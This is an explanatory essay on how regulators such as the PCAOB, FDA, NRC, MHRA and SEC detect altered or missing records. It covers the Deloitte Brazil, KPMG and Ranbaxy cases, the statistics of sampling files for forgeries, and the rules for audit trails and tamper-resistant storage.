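Congress had meanwhile passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB and added a broader crime to federal law. The U.S. Code defines that crime in *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* (2011), usually cited as 18 U.S.C. 1519. It applies to anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, conceals or falsifies a record, or makes a false entry in one, with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the proper administration of a matter within a federal agency's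 jurisdiction. It also covers acts done in contemplation of an investigation that has not yet started. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

Whether deleting a file violates section 1519 depends on the person's intent. The valve maker's technician does not violate it by clearing old pressure files because the disk is full, even if an inspector needed them. But the quality manager could go to prison for deleting the same files to hide the leaks after hearing that a federal inspector is coming. Prosecutors have to prove that intent beyond a reasonable doubt, usually from timing, messages or witnesses.

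The PCAOB's rules on audit files make such proof less important. An audit file holds the evidence behind an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. The auditor must assemble the complete file by a fixed deadline and keep it for seven years. After the deadline, nobody may remove anything from the file. An auditor may still add a document but must note the date, the reason and who prepared it. Under these rules, the technician in the valve example could later add an explanation of a strange pressure reading but could not replace the reading.

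For about two decades, auditors had to assemble their final documentation within 45 days of allowing the client to use the audit report. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) cut the deadline to 14 days. Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the change gives auditors less time to alter a file improperly, and that electronic files take less time to assemble than paper ones. The limit covers audit firms of every size for financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, according to *Meeting the PCAOB's 14-Day Evidence Deadline*, a guide from Hanzo, which sells archiving software.

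A deadline gives investigators a date to compare with a file's history, which helped them in Brazil, though it cannot physically stop anyone from editing the file.

### Deloitte Brazil

On 8 March 2012 the PCAOB told Deloitte's Brazilian firm that it would inspect two of the firm's audits for 2010, including that of the airline Gol. In the 18 days before the inspectors began their main work, the partner in charge of the Gol audit had colleagues rewrite the file, as the PCAOB's *Order Instituting Disciplinary Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing Sanctions* (2016) describes.

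They altered 56 papers from the annual audit and 14 from the quarterly reviews. Some of the changes hid the fact that the auditors had accepted Gol's plan to write off unsupported assets gradually. Others made it appear that the auditors had considered a particular accounting rule during the audit, though they had thought of it only months later. For the second audit, some discs were missing, so staff burned new ones from altered drafts and set a computer's clock back to make the discs look old. The firm assured the inspectors that nobody had changed either file after the deadline.

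The inspectors found faults in the audit but did not discover the alterations. When PCAOB investigators opened an inquiry in October 2013, the firm gave them the altered papers and withheld the originals. A senior partner later knowingly signed a false attestation that, after a reasonable search, the firm had produced everything the investigators had demanded.

According to PCAOB's *Protecting Investors through Enforcement* (2016), a speech by its enforcement director, investigators exposed the cover-up by comparing different versions of the same papers and examining the files' metadata, the automatically stored details such as when someone last changed a file. In October 2015, three and a half years after the alterations, investigators confronted the Gol partner with evidence that someone had changed two presentations. He denied it, but the firm had a separate team compare the originals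 with the papers it had handed over, and the team found all 70 alterations.

Even then, other partners told the PCAOB that the second audit's file was sound. In February 2016 investigators pointed out that some papers in that file had last-modified dates well after the deadline. By then a manager who had helped alter the Gol file had come forward with recordings he made on his phone. In one, a senior partner told him to remove evidence from his computer and keep it out of the office.

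The copies the inspectors had kept in 2012 also helped. When the firm later denied that a presentation existed, investigators could produce it from the PCAOB's own files. This showed that the denial was false, but the copy was of an altered version, so it could not show what the auditors had originally written. A copy taken before the firm learned which audits the inspectors had chosen would have been far more useful.

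Deloitte Brazil paid $8 million, then the largest civil penalty the PCAOB had imposed. It also had to hire an independent monitor and could not take on new clients for PCAOB-regulated audits until it completed certain reforms. The PCAOB disciplined 12 of the firm's former partners and staff. The PCAOB (2017) separately sanctioned the firm's former chairman and former chief executive. The chairman had learned of the alterations during the investigation and agreed to keep misleading the PCAOB.

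### KPMG

The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleges that former PCAOB officials leaked plans for inspections of KPMG's audits, which allowed KPMG partners to analyse and revise the audit files before inspectors read them. Chief Investment Officer, a trade publication, reports that senior members of the group overseeing KPMG's quality control obtained the information.

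Investigators learned of this from KPMG, not by examining the files. KPMG stated in April 2017 that an internal source had alerted it that February, and that it had then told the PCAOB and the SEC. The firm admitted wrongdoing, according to ThinkAdvisor's *KPMG to Pay $50 Million to SEC for Using Stolen Watchdog Data* (2019). The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) adds that KPMG had to retain an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. The $50 million settlement also covered cheating by KPMG staff on internal training exams, so the penalty was not for altered files alone.

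In both cases the auditors knew which files the inspectors would read. An inspector who announces the sample in advance needs a locked or outside copy of the files, because the firm has time and a reason to improve them. If inspectors find few faults in the sample, they cannot assume that the firm's other audits are equally good.

### Would a firm simply write less down?

Heavy penalties could lead firms to record less. Under section 1519, an employee can go to prison for a false entry, but the section does not mention failing to make a record. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise engineers to discuss a worrying test result by phone rather than in writing.

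Where the law requires a record, not having one also harms the firm. A toxicology laboratory without raw data cannot defend its study, and an auditor without a file cannot easily show that the audit took place. The regulator may also penalize the firm for the missing or late record itself. Deloitte's Mexican firm paid $750,000 because from 2011 to 2015 it repeatedly missed the 45-day deadline for completing files and failed to enforce its own procedures. The penalty did not require proof that the firm meant to deceive anyone. The PCAOB (2016) warned that the late filing had made improper alteration more likely, and three people on one audit had deleted and altered papers before an internal review.

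These duties cover only the records that someone thought to require. An engineer who suspects that a gauge is faulty may have no obligation to write an email about it. An inspector who doesn't know that work was done may also have no reason to ask for a record of it, a problem later illustrated by Boeing's missing record of work on an aircraft door plug. None of these cases shows how often firms respond to penalties by writing less, because it is hard to count notes that nobody wrote.

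A firm that finds fraud in its own files faces a similar temptation to stay quiet. In 1991 one commenter told the FDA that its policy gave such a firm no reason to come forward if the firm thought the fraud was unlikely to be discovered. The commenter pointed to a Defense Department programme that gave companies credit for voluntary disclosure. The FDA agreed that incentives mattered but left them to its wider policy on penalties. It would not promise to spare a cooperative firm's fraudulent applications, because the data would be just as unreliable whoever reported the fraud.

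The PCAOB did offer leniency to a manager at Deloitte Brazil who had recorded his colleagues. He had altered audit papers and lied under oath, but he was the only one of the 12 people disciplined in 2016 whom the PCAOB did not bar or suspend.

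## 1999 to 2026: sampling a firm's corrective-action files

Inspectors on a routine visit usually have a few days, no particular suspicion, and a long list of files on past failures. Two US regulators developed different ways to choose among those files. In 1999 the FDA gave its medical-device inspectors a fixed order for reviewing a firm's records, along with statistical tables for sampling them. It dropped both in 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its inspectors choose files by their importance to safety.

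### A fixed route through the factory

FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Quality Systems* (1999) introduced the Quality System Inspection Technique, or QSIT. Before QSIT, FDA inspectors often started from a known defect and worked back through the firm's quality system. That helped them focus on particular problems, but it could leave much of the system unexamined. Under QSIT, they started from the firm's procedures and then sampled records to see whether staff followed them.

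The inspector spent about a week at the firm, with roughly a day on each of four parts: management, design, production, and corrective and preventive action. A preventive action deals with a problem that has not happened yet, such as a measurement drifting towards its limit. Shorter inspections were a major goal, according to MD+DI's *Validation of FDA's New Quality System Inspection Technique*. Even on an abbreviated inspection, the FDA had its inspectors read the corrective-action files and cover either production or design.

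If the valve maker from the earlier example made valves for hospital ventilators, the FDA could inspect it. The inspector would begin with the corrective-action procedure, ask managers what they meant by words such as "timely", and then ask where the firm looked for signs of trouble. The FDA expected the firm to analyse test results, complaints, repairs and returned products, and to watch for bad trends among products that still passed.

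The inspector would next check whether reports of problems reached the corrective-action system. They would pick one or two sources, sample records from each, and see whether the firm had entered them completely, accurately and on time. A sample from the test bench's computer might include some of the twelve pressure files that never reached the quarterly report, but a sample of customer complaints could not. The inspector would also compare sources, because a leak that looks isolated in the complaints may appear repeatedly in the repair records.

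The inspector would then sample several investigations, covering more than one type of failure if possible, and check that each type also appeared in the firm's charts and summaries. For one significant failure, they would ask whether the firm had found the root cause. A firm that blamed "operator error" for the shallow groove could not test whether it had fixed the worn tool. The inspector would also sample unfinished investigations, cases where the firm had decided no action was necessary, and concessions (decisions to accept a product that fails its specification). The FDA wanted to know whether a firm had granted concessions solely to meet marketing needs.

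To judge a fix, the inspector would ask four things:

- Did it go far enough? If the same cutting tool also shapes another valve model, the firm should have considered that model too. The FDA warned inspectors to discuss this without seeming to request a recall.
- Did it work? The inspector would look for similar leaks after the change and for evidence that the firm had tested the fix before adopting it.
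- Did it cause new trouble? More frequent tool changes give technicians more chances to fit a tool badly.
- Did it happen? The inspector might go to the machine and look at the tool.

Finally, the inspector would check that news of the problem had reached senior managers and the people responsible for quality.

This route was good at finding firms that investigated problems badly or left them open. It was weaker against forgery, because most of its steps compared one of the firm's documents with another. Inspectors had the best chance of seeing something a forger had not prepared when they visited the machine and checked a data source. Medtech Insight's *FDA Investigators Play Fast And Loose With Quality System Inspection Technique* reports that the technique's predictability also let firms prepare for an audit, and that inspections became less predictable when investigators departed from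 it.

### What 72 clean files prove

The inspector used two tables in FDA's *Sampling Plans* to decide how many files to read. One table gave 95 percent confidence and the other 99 percent, which an inspector might prefer for a life-supporting device. This is the last row of the 95 percent table.

| Upper limit on the share of faulty files | Sample size if no file is faulty | If one is faulty | If two are faulty |
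|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 72 | 115 | 157 |

An inspector who draws 72 files at random and finds nothing wrong can be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of all the files are faulty. If the sample contains one faulty file, it must include 115 files to support the same conclusion, and if it contains two, 157. At a firm with 2,000 files, 5 percent is 100 files, so many could be faulty even when the sample is clean.

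If 5 percent of a large set of files are faulty, each file drawn has a 95 percent chance of being sound, and the chance that all 72 are sound is 0.95^72, or about 2.5 percent. The usual one-sided test at 95 percent confidence allows a 5 percent chance of passing such a set, and 59 files would be enough for that. Starting with 72 leaves room to extend the sample without exceeding 5 percent. An inspector might start with 72 files, go on to 115 after finding one fault, and go on to 157 after finding a second. If exactly 5 percent of the files are faulty, the chance of passing at one of the three stages is about 4 percent.

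Inspectors could also choose a much weaker test. Under the top row of the same table, an inspector who found no faults in eleven files could conclude only that no more than 30 percent of all the files were faulty. The FDA let inspectors take their available time into account, and an inspector with one day for all the corrective-action files may well have preferred to check eleven rather than 72.

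The agency added that no number of violations was acceptable. The columns for one and two faulty files helped an inspector judge how widespread a problem was, but the firm still had to answer for each fault. If there were about 30 files or fewer, the inspector could read them all. When the findings might lead to official action, the inspector had to report the number of files in the population, the table and row used, and the sample size. This let readers of the inspection report see whether a clean sample contained 11 files or 72.

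### The chance of catching a false file

The FDA's tables help to estimate how common a fault is. An inspector looking for forgery instead wants to know the chance that the sample will contain at least one false file, because a single one may be enough to justify a deeper investigation.

Let *N* be the number of files, *d* the number of false ones, and *n* the number the inspector draws at random. Any particular false file has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample. The chance that all of them stay out is approximately

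(1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*

The exact chance is slightly lower, because the inspector does not draw the same file twice. To find the sample size that keeps the chance of missing everything down to a chosen level β, the inspector rearranges the formula:

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

Suppose the valve maker has 2,000 corrective-action files, 20 of them are false, and the inspector reads 60. Each false file has a 97 percent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 20 are left out is 0.97^20, or about 54 percent, so the inspector has about a 46 percent chance of reading at least one. To raise that chance to 95 percent (β = 0.05), the inspector has to read about 278 files. If only one file is false, the inspector has to read 1,900 of the 2,000 for the same 95 percent chance.

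These figures assume that an inspector always recognises a false file, but a competent forgery may look like any other record. If the inspector has only a 50 percent chance of recognising each false file in the sample, the chance that a given false file is both sampled and recognised falls from 3 percent to 1.5 percent. The chance of catching at least one of the 20 is then 1 − 0.985^20, or about 26 percent.

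| False files among 2,000 | Chance of recognising one | Files read | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Certain | 60 | 46 percent |
| 20 | Half | 60 | 26 percent |
| 20 | Certain | 278 | 95 percent |
| 20 | Half | 556 | 95 percent |
| 1 | Certain | 1,900 | 95 percent |
| 1 | Half | 2,000 | 50 percent |

The rows with 20 false files and a recognition rate of half also rest on the assumption that missing one forgery doesn't make the inspector more likely to miss another. If one person forged all 20 in the same way, an inspector who is fooled by one may be fooled by the rest. In the extreme case, the inspector recognises either all of them or none, and the chance with 60 files falls to about 23 percent. Better training, or an outside record to compare with the file, may then help more than a larger sample.

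Regulators do not need a proportionally larger sample for a large firm if the share of false files stays the same. If 200 of 20,000 files are false, a sample of 60 still has about a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them. Small numbers of false files are hard to catch in an archive of any size.

A clean sample also gives an upper limit on the share of bad files. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is the share *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*. If an inspector finds no errors in 100 files, up to about 3 percent of all the files may still contain one, which would be 60 files for the valve maker. The limit covers only errors the inspector would have recognised in files on the population list. The same formulas apply to other large collections of records, including the messages between AI agents that outside investigators sampled in 2026.

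### How nuclear inspectors choose

Appendix B, the 1970 rule on quality at nuclear plants, requires owners to correct their failures. NRC inspectors check this under Inspection Procedure 71152, without starting from a sampling table. The version in force since 1 September 2026, NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), divides the work across the year. Inspectors visiting for other subjects also check whether the plant has noticed and corrected its own problems. Twice a year, inspectors look for trends. They also study seven to nine issues a year in depth, for a total of 90 to 110 hours per site. Every three years, a team, usually of two people, spends a week judging the whole programme.

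If 20 of a plant's 2,000 files were false, a random sample of seven would have about a 7 percent chance of including at least one of them. The NRC instead relies on its inspectors' knowledge of the plant to choose files, and some inspectors are permanently stationed there. They use the plant's risk analysis to find the equipment whose failure would matter most. They also consider earlier violations, employees' concerns, temporary logs in the control room, and databases at the owner's head office. For some issues the team goes back at least five years, because pipes can erode and electronics can age too slowly for a shorter review to show the pattern.

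The inspectors also look for problems that never became files. They compare the problems they notice themselves with those the plant has recorded. A department that reports very few problems can warrant a closer look, because it may have set its reporting threshold too high. Inspectors search for repeated repair orders, relaxed acceptance limits, and decisions to use a defective part as it is, any of which may mean that staff have got used to a fault. They can interview workers too. The NRC suggests asking whether a supervisor has to approve new entries in the system, and whether workers have heard of anyone suffering for raising a concern.

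After a plant corrects a significant problem, the NRC expects it to check whether the correction worked and to devise a new one if it didn't. The NRC (2001) already told inspectors to focus on whether corrections worked rather than on how the plant administered them. In 2003 the agency strengthened its reviews of long-standing problems in response to lessons from Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where leaking acid had eaten deep into the reactor vessel's lid.

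The NRC has since cut the time its teams spend on this work. Under NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023), the version that took effect in January 2024, a team came every two years and had about 250 hours. A team now has 64 to 81 hours every three years, so the average has dropped from about 125 hours a year to about 24. The agency also raised the minimum number of in-depth studies from four to seven a year, but the added studies replace only about a quarter of the hours the team lost. More frequent studies may find a single bad correction sooner, but a team with one week will have more trouble connecting many small failures across departments.

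### The new device rules of February 2026

On 2 February 2026 the FDA also moved to choosing records by risk. That day its Quality Management System Regulation for device makers took effect, incorporating ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems. The agency said in *QMSR*, a notice about the change, that it wanted its rules to be more consistent with those of other regulators. It stopped using QSIT because it had built the technique around the old regulation.

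FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), Compliance Program 7382.850, contains the replacement instructions. Investigators start by learning what the firm makes and how its products could hurt someone. They read the firm's risk analysis, pick requirements that relate to those dangers, and check whether the firm has carried out its protective measures. For a ventilator valve, they might start with the danger that a patient gets too little air, find the firm's limit on groove depth, and follow that limit to the cutting machine and the complaint files.

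The FDA groups the requirements into six areas of the quality system, plus four sets of other rules, such as those on reporting injuries. On most inspections, the investigator must examine at least one element in each of the six areas. A baseline inspection, or one before the agency approves a high-risk device, has a longer fixed list of elements to examine. The new minimum covers more of the firm than the old abbreviated inspection did, but it leaves more to the investigator's judgment.

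Investigators now also use that judgment, instead of the sampling tables, to choose which records to read, and they can read more if the first files raise questions. The FDA said at its April 2026 briefing that it had not changed its threshold for acting against a firm.

Whether this is an improvement depends on where the false files are. In the valve maker's example, 20 of the 2,000 files are false. An investigator might consider 100 of the files especially risky because they concern ventilator valves. If all 20 false files are in that group, reading ten of the 100 gives about a 90 percent chance of catching one. A random sample of 60 from the full list would include only three files from the group on average, and would still have a 46 percent chance of catching a false one.

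If the false files concern a cheap connector that the investigator regards as harmless, reading all 100 ventilator files will catch none of them. A random sample still has a 46 percent chance of catching at least one. It is also harder for a firm to prepare for, because the firm can guess that an investigator will ask about its most dangerous product but not which connector file will be drawn.

An investigator could combine the two methods. With time for 60 files, they might choose 30 from the risky group and draw 30 at random from the full list. The random half alone would have about a 26 percent chance of including at least one of the 20 false files, wherever they were. That chance is modest, but because any file could be drawn, a forger could not be sure that any part of the archive would escape review.

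### Should inspectors read the firm's own audits?

For more than forty years, FDA inspectors generally did not read a firm's internal audit reports on routine visits, even though those reports might already have identified the problems the inspectors were looking for. The agency announced this policy in December 1978 with its Good Laboratory Practice rule and later applied the policy to every industry it regulates. It issued the written version, Compliance Policy Guide 130.300, in March 1983 and revised it in 1989, 1996 and 2007 (FDA, 2007).

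The FDA's reason was that it wanted firms' audits to be "candid and meaningful". An auditor who expects a regulator to read the report may leave out a suspicion or understate a serious fault. Managers then learn less about their own factory and may correct fewer problems. On this argument, the regulator is better off not seeing the reports if that keeps them honest.

The policy had limits. FDA (2007) allowed inspectors to read audit reports in four situations:

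- a directed or for-cause inspection of a company that sponsors or monitors a clinical trial
- litigation, including a grand jury subpoena
- an inspection under a warrant, where a statute gives access to the records
- a judicial search warrant

Inspectors also kept their access to the records that regulations require on product failures and manufacturing errors, so a firm could not hide the investigation of a leaking valve by putting it in an audit report. The agency could ask the firm to attest that it had carried out its audits and made any necessary corrections.

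QSIT inspectors therefore had to judge an audit without seeing its findings. The FDA let them read the audit procedure and schedule, examine the raw data the auditors had used, and ask the auditors how long they had spent and which documents they had examined. Serious faults that had existed both before and after the last audit were evidence of a poor audit. The inspector could ask the auditors whether they had noticed the faults and, if they had, find out whether managers had acted. The same protection covered supplier audits and managers' reviews of the quality system.

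FDA's *Questions and Answers Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements Records and Reports* lets drug makers go further and discard a routine internal audit report once they have verified all the corrections. They must keep the records of the corrective actions. If an audit leads a firm to change how long it mixes a drug, an inspector can still see the new mixing time in the production record. But once the report is gone, nobody can check whether it also contained findings that managers decided were not problems.

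The old device regulation itself contained the exemption, so adopting the international standard would remove it unless the FDA added it back. Many commenters on the proposed rule noticed this. *FDA inspections* (LeBlanc, 2024), a post on a forum for regulatory professionals, quotes the agency's summary of their comments. Most asked the FDA to keep the exemption, some offered wording for it, and the rest asked whether inspectors would have access to the exempt reports. One commenter pointed out that the QSIT guide also protected these reports.

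The FDA left the exemption out. At the April 2026 briefing, an official explained that harmonisation with the international standard had been central to the new regulation. That justifies having the same rule as other countries, but it does not answer the argument from candour, which the agency had made for decades. A better answer might be that a regulator needs to know when managers ignored a warning. An inspector can see this directly in an audit report, but with only the raw data has to guess what managers understood from it.

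The FDA expects investigators to cover the audit process during baseline and pre-approval inspections, and lets them read audit reports during other inspections if the reports become relevant. After a recall caused by a design fault, for example, an investigator might look at how the firm had audited its design work. Investigators can also read reports from before February 2026, which auditors wrote while the FDA was promising not to look at them during routine inspections. Frank reports from that period may now cause firms more trouble than vague ones.

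NRC inspectors can discourage vague audits. They may review a sample of a plant's audits and self-assessments, and they count it against the plant if the audits do not match what the NRC has found. Omitting a known fault is also risky for an auditor, since an inspector may find it independently. This works only if inspectors do enough checking of their own, which will be harder for the NRC's smaller teams.

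The change applies only to device makers. In February 2026, after the new regulation had taken effect, the FDA's website still listed the 2007 policy as final guidance. The agency had added a notice at the top that described the new device regulation and encouraged manufacturers to review it. But it had left the old text in place below, including the promise that inspectors would not read routine audit reports at "any regulated entity", which specifically covered audits under the old device rule. A device maker would have been wrong to rely on that promise, because guidance does not override the regulation. The promise still applied to laboratories that test drugs on animals.

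At the April briefing, two months into the new system, FDA officials gave no figures on what investigators had found in audit reports or whether firms had begun to write them differently. The agency may be able to find out whether the writing has changed, because its investigators can read reports from before and after the new system began. They could compare how many faults a firm's auditors recorded in each period and how plainly they described them. A drop in recorded faults could mean that the factory had improved or that its auditors had become less candid, but investigators could compare the drop with the number of faults they found there themselves.

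## 2005 to 2022: keeping electronic originals intact

A technician who corrects a paper record under the 1978 laboratory rule must leave the old figure readable. Saving a file on a computer normally replaces the old figure and leaves no sign of the change. As laboratories and factories moved from notebooks to computers, regulators had to decide what counted as an original record when anyone with a password could rewrite it.

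A stack of 200 printed charts would look complete to an inspector at the valve maker even if a technician had deleted the twelve unreported tests. The bench computer may list the deletions, but if four technicians share the login "bench1", the inspector cannot tell who made them. And if technicians can change the computer's clock, a test they ran in October can carry an August date. Staff at Deloitte's Brazilian firm backdated their replacement discs this way.

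A printout can mislead even when nobody has deleted any data. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) gives the example of an infrared spectrometer, which identifies a substance by the light it absorbs. A reviewer can reopen the instrument's data file, which contains the full range of readings, and enlarge any part. A printed page may show only some of that range and leave out signs of a contaminant.

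### False test dates at Ranbaxy

Drug companies store samples of a medicine and test them at set intervals to learn how long it keeps its strength. In annual reports to the FDA in 2006 and 2007, the Indian generic-drug maker Ranbaxy gave false dates for some of these tests. It had run some weeks or months later than it reported. It had run others on the same day or within a few days of each other, instead of months apart as planned, so the results could not show how the drug changed over time.

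Dinesh Thakur, a manager at Ranbaxy, worked on a 2004 internal review that found the company lacked the data behind results it had given to regulators. He resigned the following year and reported the company to the FDA. Inspectors later found incomplete testing records at two Ranbaxy plants in India, Paonta Sahib and Dewas. The agency barred imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs (Tucker, 2013, *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*). In February 2009 it also applied the Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib, under which it stopped reviewing applications that relied on the plant's data.

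In May 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. According to International Business Times, three were for adulterated drugs and four for false statements to the FDA. Ranbaxy paid $500 million, which Bloomberg Law's *Generic Firm Ranbaxy Pays $500 Million To Resolve Cases Over Rx Manufacturing* (2013) breaks down into a $130 million criminal fine, a $20 million forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. Thakur received about $48.6 million under a law that rewards people who report fraud against the government.

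Under US drug law, a drug is "adulterated" if its maker's methods or controls fall short of good manufacturing practice, even if nobody finds anything wrong with the drug itself. Good practice includes keeping complete test records, so a company can break the law by selling a sound drug whose test records are incomplete.

Inspectors can check a reported test date against the instrument's timestamp on the data file, as long as analysts cannot change the instrument's clock. But the Ranbaxy case is weak evidence that inspectors would think to do this unprompted, because Thakur had told the FDA where to look.

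### Rules for an electronic original

By 2018 FDA inspectors were finding more and more problems of this kind. The agency's guidance does not bind companies, but it interprets regulations that do, including one that requires laboratories to keep "complete data derived from all tests". *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), from the UK medicines regulator MHRA, addresses much the same topics. Both agencies use the acronym ALCOA for the qualities of a good record. Neither agency regulates gas valves, but the valve maker's bench can illustrate what they want.

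| Quality | What it would mean at the test bench |
|---|---|
| Attributable | Each technician has a separate login, and the file names the one who ran the test |
| Legible | The firm can still open the file years later, and earlier values remain readable |
| Contemporaneous | The computer saves readings during the test and takes the time from a clock that technicians cannot change |
| Original | The firm keeps the first pressure file or a true copy of it |
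| Accurate | The readings match the real pressure, and nobody has altered them |

Some companies and regulators add four more words: complete, consistent, enduring and available. The MHRA says that these only emphasise what it already expected.

An audit trail serves the same purpose as ink corrections on paper. The software automatically records who created, changed or deleted a file and when, and it keeps the earlier version. The MHRA also wants the reason for each change recorded. It says that ordinary users should not be able to switch the trail off, and that the system should record it if a system administrator does. Both agencies want administrators to have no stake in the results. At the valve maker, the quality manager who reports the failure rate should not also hold the password needed to delete files.

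Someone also has to read the trail. The FDA compares this to looking at the cross-outs on a paper record, and it expects the people who review a record to review its trail at the same time, for example before the company releases a batch of drugs. The MHRA lets reviewers use an exception report, which picks out types of change the company has defined as abnormal, instead of reading every login and keystroke. This saves a lot of time, but a reviewer who relies on it will miss any tampering that the company's definitions don't cover.

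A shared login makes the audit trail much less useful, because any of several people could have made an entry. MHRA (2015) told companies not to use a login that cannot distinguish between individuals. Its 2018 guidance tells them to use individual accounts wherever the software supports them, even if they have to buy more licences. For an old machine that supports only one user account, a company can keep a paper log of who used it. The FDA accepts a shared account for viewing data, but not for a second person's review of a test, because that reviewer must be identifiable.

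A company may replace an original with a true copy. Under the MHRA's definition, somebody has to verify, with a dated signature or a tested automatic process, that the copy contains the same information as the original, including its context and structure. The copy can be in a different file format but must keep the audit trail and metadata such as the time, the user and the instrument. If a reviewer could recalculate a result from the original, they should normally be able to recalculate it from the copy. A printout of a spectrometer file is therefore not a true copy. A printout from a simple laboratory scale that stores no data can be acceptable, because the printed slip is the original.

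For laboratory safety studies in Britain, MHRA's *Guidance on GxP data integrity* (2018) now gives precedence to a September 2021 document from the OECD, which sets international standards for laboratory practice. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft revision of Annex 11, the EU's rules for computer systems in drug manufacturing.

### Testing until it passes

The FDA prohibits companies from testing sample after sample until one passes, a practice it calls "testing into compliance". Suppose a batch fails 80 percent of tests. An analyst has a 20 percent chance of getting a pass from one test, but about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8^5) from up to five tests, if the results are independent.

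An inspector can look for unreported tests in a laboratory instrument's own list of runs. Many drug laboratories use a chromatograph, which separates a dissolved sample into its ingredients and draws a peak for each. A larger peak means more of the ingredient. In an invented example, tablets from batch 61 must contain between 95 and 105 percent of the dose on the label.

| Time | Label typed by the analyst | Dose found | In the laboratory's report? |
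|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Standard solution | 100.1 percent | Yes |
| 09:24 | Trial 1 | 93.9 percent | No |
| 09:46 | Trial 2 | 94.2 percent | No |
| 10:08 | Batch 61 | Analyst stopped the run | No |
| 10:31 | Batch 61 | 95.4 percent | Yes |
| 10:53 | Batch 61 | 95.8 percent | Yes |

The inspector matches every result in the report to a run and asks about the three runs left over. The inspector opens the data files for the two trials. If the analyst was only warming up the machine, the files should show the standard solution, a mixture of known strength. If the files show the pattern of peaks that the batch 61 tablets produce, the analyst probably tested the batch, saw it fail twice, and hid the failures under a harmless name. The inspector also asks who stopped the 10:08 run and why.

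A laboratory may have an innocent reason for running an extra test or excluding a result. The FDA lets laboratories check an instrument with a real drug sample, but only if they follow a written procedure and use a sample with well-known properties from a batch other than the one being tested. A laboratory may also set aside a failed result if it can show a sound scientific reason, such as a faulty injection. It must document the investigation and show the failed result to the quality staff who decide on the batch. The FDA also wants laboratories to record and investigate stopped runs, and to save data after each injection rather than at the end of a series.

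An analyst can also turn a failure into a pass without running another test. Moving the line drawn at the base of a peak changes the peak's measured size, and therefore the calculated dose. The inspector therefore looks at every version of the calculation. The FDA requires laboratories to keep them all, and the MHRA wants a reviewer to be able to see whether someone adjusted the settings step by step until the result improved.

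All of this assumes that the list of runs is complete. The runs in the example start about 22 minutes apart, so a gap of 44 minutes might mean someone deleted one. The inspector can check for missing run numbers, compare the list with the logbook beside the instrument, or ask the IT department whether anyone requested changes to the data after its review. The MHRA suggests that a company's own reviewers routinely ask, "is this the only data generated as part of this activity?"

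### Copies that hold up in court

The laboratory could delete the two trial runs after the investigator finds them, so the investigator needs a copy. Drug makers must let FDA investigators copy their records as well as read them, including electronic data and emails that support production, such as an email authorising the release of a batch. The investigator should ask for the data file with its metadata and audit trail, because a printed list would omit most of what makes the trials suspicious.

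The copy may later be used as evidence, so the investigator must be able to show where it came from. They label it with an identifying number, the date and their initials, and record who supplied it and from which system. They can then testify that the exhibit in court is the file they took from the laboratory. In US federal courts, the side that offers a record has to show that the record is what they claim. Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that an electronic copy is identical to the original, usually by comparing a short fingerprint calculated from each file. That person may then not have to appear as a witness.

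With such a copy, the investigator can prove what was on the laboratory's computer that Tuesday, but not what the file contained before any earlier alteration. The PCAOB's inspectors in Brazil faced the same limitation.

### Write-once storage and outside archives

US securities regulators tried to prevent such changes by controlling how records were stored. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 required broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for their customers or for themselves, to store any electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The requirement dates from 1997, when firms used optical disks and microfilm, according to the National Law Review.

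In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, described in its *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). A firm may now keep records in an ordinary system that allows changes, as long as an audit trail records every change and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it. The firm must be able to recreate the original from the trail. If the SEC asks, the firm must supply both the record and the trail in a format that common software can read. The agency wanted to let firms use the systems they already ran for their business. Broker-dealers had to comply by 3 May 2023.

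The audit-trail alternative is cheaper for firms than write-once storage. If a trader tries to change a record on a write-once disk, the attempt fails and may leave no trace, while an audit trail would show who made the change and what the record contained before. But the firm runs the software that writes the trail, so the SEC has to trust the firm's administrators.

The same amendments made an outside check optional. Broker-dealers previously had to hire a third party that could download their records and promised to help regulators do so. Under SEC (2022), a senior executive of the firm can make that promise instead. The executive can probably find the right files faster than an outsider, but the regulator then has no outsider who could hand over the records without the firm's cooperation.

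Many firms now store their records on another company's servers. Cloud providers had told the SEC that they could not sign its usual undertaking, because the broker-dealer controls the records and the provider only owns the machines. If the broker-dealer can open the records without the provider's help, the provider can now sign a different undertaking, which acknowledges that the records belong to the broker-dealer and promises not to obstruct the SEC's access. Because the broker-dealer still controls access to the records, the provider does not safeguard them independently.

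The MHRA also lets drug companies use outside archives and cloud services. It expects the contract to give regulators timely access and to specify who will keep the files readable as software ages. It wants archives to be secure enough that nobody can alter or delete a record without detection. An outside archive can be more useful to an inspector if it receives each file soon after the test and refuses requests from the company to replace it.

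### Fingerprints and chains

An archive's staff can still be careless or take bribes, and write-once equipment protects records only if its operator runs it correctly. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log in which outsiders can detect changes even if the company running it is dishonest.

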